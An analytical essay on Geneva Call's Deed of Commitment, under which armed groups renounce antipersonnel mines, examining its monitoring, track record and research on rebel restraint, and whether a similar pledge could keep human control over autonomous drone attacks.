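Lawyers disagree about why an armed group should have to follow rules it never accepted. A common answer is that a state makes law for everyone on its territory, so its treaties bind rebels just as its criminal law does. Rebels who deny the state's authority will not be persuaded. Some argue that a group that governs territory takes on a government's duties, an argument that fits the Houthis better than a small cell. Others argue that customary law binds any party organised enough to fight a war, or that international criminal law binds every fighter personally, whatever the status of his group. Basing the obligation on the group's own consent gives its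 leaders the most reason to feel bound, but it would let a group escape the law by refusing to consent.

None of these theories explains why a group would comply. The Islamic State used chemical weapons even though lawyers widely considered the ban binding on it. Bongard and Somer point out that groups may not feel bound by rules they had no part in making. Neither Common Article 3 nor Protocol II provides for anyone to monitor compliance.

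A group that complies may get no credit. The UN publishes a list of forces that recruit, kill or rape children in war. To leave the list, an armed group must agree on a plan with the UN, and the government it is fighting must allow the talks. If the government refuses, the group apparently stays on the list even after it stops these abuses.

### How the Deed of Commitment works

Geneva Call grew out of the campaign against landmines and has sought pledges from armed groups since 2000. Kwik's proposals for autonomous weapons would work through the states that supply them. Yoon observes that this avoids treating armed groups as legal entities. Geneva Call deals with the groups directly, but its Deed of Commitment avoids the question of recognition by stating that signing does not change a group's legal status.

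After talks that may last years, the group's leaders sign the Deed, usually in the room in Geneva's city hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Geneva Call and the canton of Geneva countersign, and the canton keeps the document. The group promises never to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, to destroy any it has, and to help clear those in the ground. Its leaders must order commanders and fighters to comply, train them, and punish those who disobey.

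Next, the group reports on what it has done, using a form modelled on the one states use under the Mine Ban Treaty. By early 2012, 38 of the 41 signatory groups had reported, and the other three had dissolved soon after signing. States have stricter reporting duties, but only 54 to 79 per cent of them filed their annual updates each year. The groups' reports varied in quality, and some groups did not give precise stockpile numbers.

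Geneva Call checks these reports against information from journalists, mine-clearance organisations and local campaigners. The Deed also lets it inspect any area where there may be mines. On paper, this goes further than the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no routine outside monitoring.

If somebody alleges a breach of the Deed, Geneva Call asks the group for an explanation and consults other sources, but the only penalty in the Deed is publicity. By 2012, Geneva Call had looked into allegations against six signatories. All six replied, four after investigating their own forces, and Geneva Call found conclusive evidence of a violation by one.

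In May 2009, a mine killed several Turkish soldiers near Çukurca, in south-eastern Turkey. The army blamed the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had pledged in 2006 not to use anti-personnel mines. The newspaper *Taraf* then reported that the army had laid the mine itself, and prosecutors later charged a Turkish general. Even when investigators can examine a mine, they may need evidence from inside an army to establish who laid it.

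Bongard and Somer describe the signatories' overall record as good, but both worked for Geneva Call. Its monitors could not easily reach some areas, and some informants withheld details to protect their sources. A lack of conclusive evidence may therefore mean that nobody could investigate.

### Signatures and destroyed mines

The number of signatories has grown slowly, especially since 2012. Geneva Call (2007) counted 34, there were 41 by February 2012, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 48. By 2012, 19 of the 41 no longer existed as armed groups because they had joined a government, dissolved or given up fighting.

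The Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, counts at least 70 groups that have renounced antipersonnel mines since 1997, including through their own declarations or peace agreements. It found no new promises between January 2024 and October 2025.

The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, is the clearest example of a group that carried out its pledge. According to Geneva Call, it destroyed its last 2,485 stockpiled mines in January 2019, bringing the total it had destroyed to 20,493. Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, signed a pledge in 2002 and destroyed 48 mines in 2008, according to a press release in the ICRC's online casebook.

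The signatories had together destroyed more than 20,000 mines by 2012. Adding the Polisario Front's last batch gives a total of at least 22,500. States in the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million. The difference should not count heavily against the armed groups, because many of them make mines when they need them and never have a large stockpile to destroy. For those groups, ending production matters far more than destroying stockpiles.

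### Who still lays mines

The Landmine Monitor counts the countries where armed groups use mines, because it cannot reliably count the groups themselves, which split, merge and operate in the same areas. In 2010 and 2011 it confirmed such use in only four countries, the fewest since it began reporting in 1999. Its *Major Findings* (2025) lists 13, ten of them members of the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a summary of the Monitor's 2026 edition by one of its contributors, reports use by armed groups in Colombia, India, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sudan, and several parts of western and central Africa.

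A promise to give up mines can fail when a group splits, as happened in Colombia. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), once among the world's heaviest users of mines, gave them up as part of a peace agreement, but fighters who broke away no longer obeyed FARC's leaders and kept using them. The government recorded 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024 and attributed 708 of them to FARC dissidents. It recorded another 788 incidents in the first seven months of 2025, a rate of about 1,350 a year.

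In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it use mines widely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 1,891 people there in 2025, more than in any other country. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines notes that many of the militias' "landmines" are roadside bombs that a fighter sets off, while others explode when stepped on. The militias therefore know how to keep a person in the loop, but some also use weapons that attack with nobody watching.

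Some groups still use landmines but try to limit the harm. The Karen National Liberation Army warned villagers before it mined a road in eastern Myanmar in January 2025, but the mines still killed a Buddhist monk. Maoist insurgents in India have announced which areas they mined and admitted responsibility for killing a villager. Both groups evidently care what local people think of them, but not enough to stop using mines.

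States have also weakened the ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, all five citing the threat from Russia. No other humanitarian disarmament treaty has had as many exits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension during a war. It has also used drones to drop mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's planned total is more than 600 times the number of mines that armed groups are known to have destroyed under the Deed.

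An insurgent commander can now point out that democracies with modern armies say they need mines. But the withdrawals do not fully explain why armed groups stopped making new promises, because the Monitor had already found none for nearly two years when the first withdrawals took effect, although governments had announced them some months earlier. The treaty still binds 162 states, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict.

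### What research finds about restraint

Political scientists have studied which armed groups show restraint, mainly by comparing how they treat civilians. Hyeran Jo's *Compliant Rebels* (2015) uses statistics and case studies from civil conflicts after the Cold War to examine whether rebels killed civilians, recruited children and let the Red Cross visit prisoners. Jo found that groups complied more with international law when they wanted legitimacy with people at home and abroad who care about human rights.

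Tanisha Fazal reaches a related conclusion in *Wars of Law* (2018), using data on civil wars since 1816. Secessionists attacked civilians less often than other rebels did, she argues, because they need foreign governments to recognise the state they hope to create. But governments rarely reward good conduct with recognition, so secessionists may eventually conclude that restraint gains them nothing.

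In *Violence and Restraint in Civil War* (2016), Jessica Stanton examined violence by governments and rebels in civil wars from 1989 to 2010, with in-depth studies of six countries. She found that many governments and rebel groups largely avoided attacking civilians. She argues that this restraint is strategic, because forces that need broad support at home or diplomatic support abroad lose more by killing civilians. The Indian Maoists fit this explanation only partly. They depend on villagers and express regret when a mine kills one, but they keep laying mines.

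Leaders who want restraint also need their fighters to obey. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study commissioned by the Red Cross, compared state armies with armed groups of different structures, including alliances in northern Mali and cattle-keeping communities in South Sudan. Orders, training and punishment had the most influence in forces with a clear hierarchy. In looser groups, fighters also listened to elders, religious leaders and one another. The study concluded that teaching the law works better when it is tied to the fighters' own values. The Deed relies heavily on leaders giving orders, so it suits a disciplined insurgent army much better than a loose alliance.

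Foreign sponsors can make a group more or less restrained. *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), by Idean Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood, compares data on foreign support for rebels with data on killings of civilians. They argue that foreign money makes a group less dependent on local people and so less careful with their lives. The effect depends on the sponsor, because democracies and states with strong human rights lobbies have more reason to object to atrocities. A group with several sponsors is harder to restrain, since no single sponsor can cut off all its support.

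These studies all found that restraint varies with whose support a group needs. They are weaker evidence that this need causes the restraint, because a group that wants recognition may also be better organised or have more secure territory. They also measure how groups treat people, not whether groups give up a particular type of weapon. A group could use autonomous drones against tanks while sparing civilians, or massacre civilians with piloted drones.

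### Whether a signature changes anything

Groups that sign the Deed may have had little use for mines before they signed. Suppose 40 of 100 armed groups do not need mines and the other 60 rely on them. If 36 of the 40 sign and only four of the 60 do, then 90 per cent of the signatories will comply even if the Deed changes nobody's behaviour.

The list of signatories somewhat supports this suspicion. Bongard and Somer say FARC and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers were probably the heaviest users of mines among armed groups, and neither signed. Burundi's largest rebel movement signed in December 2003, weeks after making peace with the government. The Polisario Front destroyed its stockpile during a ceasefire with Morocco that had held since 1991.

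Other cases suggest that the pledge can matter. The Sudan People's Liberation Army had used mines and signed in 2001, more than three years before its war ended. The Polisario Front no longer had a stockpile when its ceasefire collapsed in November 2020. Neither the Monitor's 2025 list of places where armed groups used mines nor the 2026 summary includes Western Sahara. The group may have had little need for mines because the fighting there has been limited, but the pledge it made before the fighting resumed seems to have held.

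A better test would compare groups that had used mines equally often and were still fighting, only some of which had signed the Deed. Researchers would need to know how many mines each group laid before and after the signing. Reliable counts like Colombia's are rare, and Colombia's cover groups that never signed.

### From mines to human approval

A pledge about human approval would be harder to check than one about mines. A deminer who digs up a pressure plate knows that the bomb was designed to be set off by its victim. In October 2012 the Taliban, who had condemned antipersonnel mines in 1998, claimed that their fighters set off every bomb by remote control. UN monitors in Afghanistan could contradict the claim because they had been recording deaths from the group's pressure-plate bombs for years. If a group claimed that a pilot had approved every drone attack, investigators would seldom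 find similar physical evidence in the wreckage, because software usually handles the approval step.

The stigma against mines also depends on what they do after a battle. They stay in fields and on paths for decades, maiming farmers and children in the communities where the armed group lives and recruits. An autonomous drone that hits a cattle lorry does its damage once. The driver's family will blame the group for killing him, but they will probably not know or care whether software or a pilot chose the lorry. The pressures that Jo and Stanton describe would therefore push a group to kill fewer civilians, but would favour a human in the loop only if the group believed that pilots made fewer mistakes than software.

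Groups that gave up mines could still use bombs that a fighter sets off, which made the promise easier to keep. A pledge on drones could similarly forbid software to choose people as targets but allow piloted drones and terminal guidance. Jamming makes that alternative less attractive. When US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan jammed the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, insurgents turned to wires, which a person still had to trigger, and to pressure plates, which the victim set off. An insurgent group whose pilots keep losing contact with their drones would face a similar choice between keeping a person in control and giving up that control.

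Geneva Call's method could still work for groups that want recognition and have disciplined fighters. Their leaders could order crews not to launch drones that search for people, and let inspectors examine stocks and question the crews. Groups could more easily promise this now than after their commanders come to depend on these drones.
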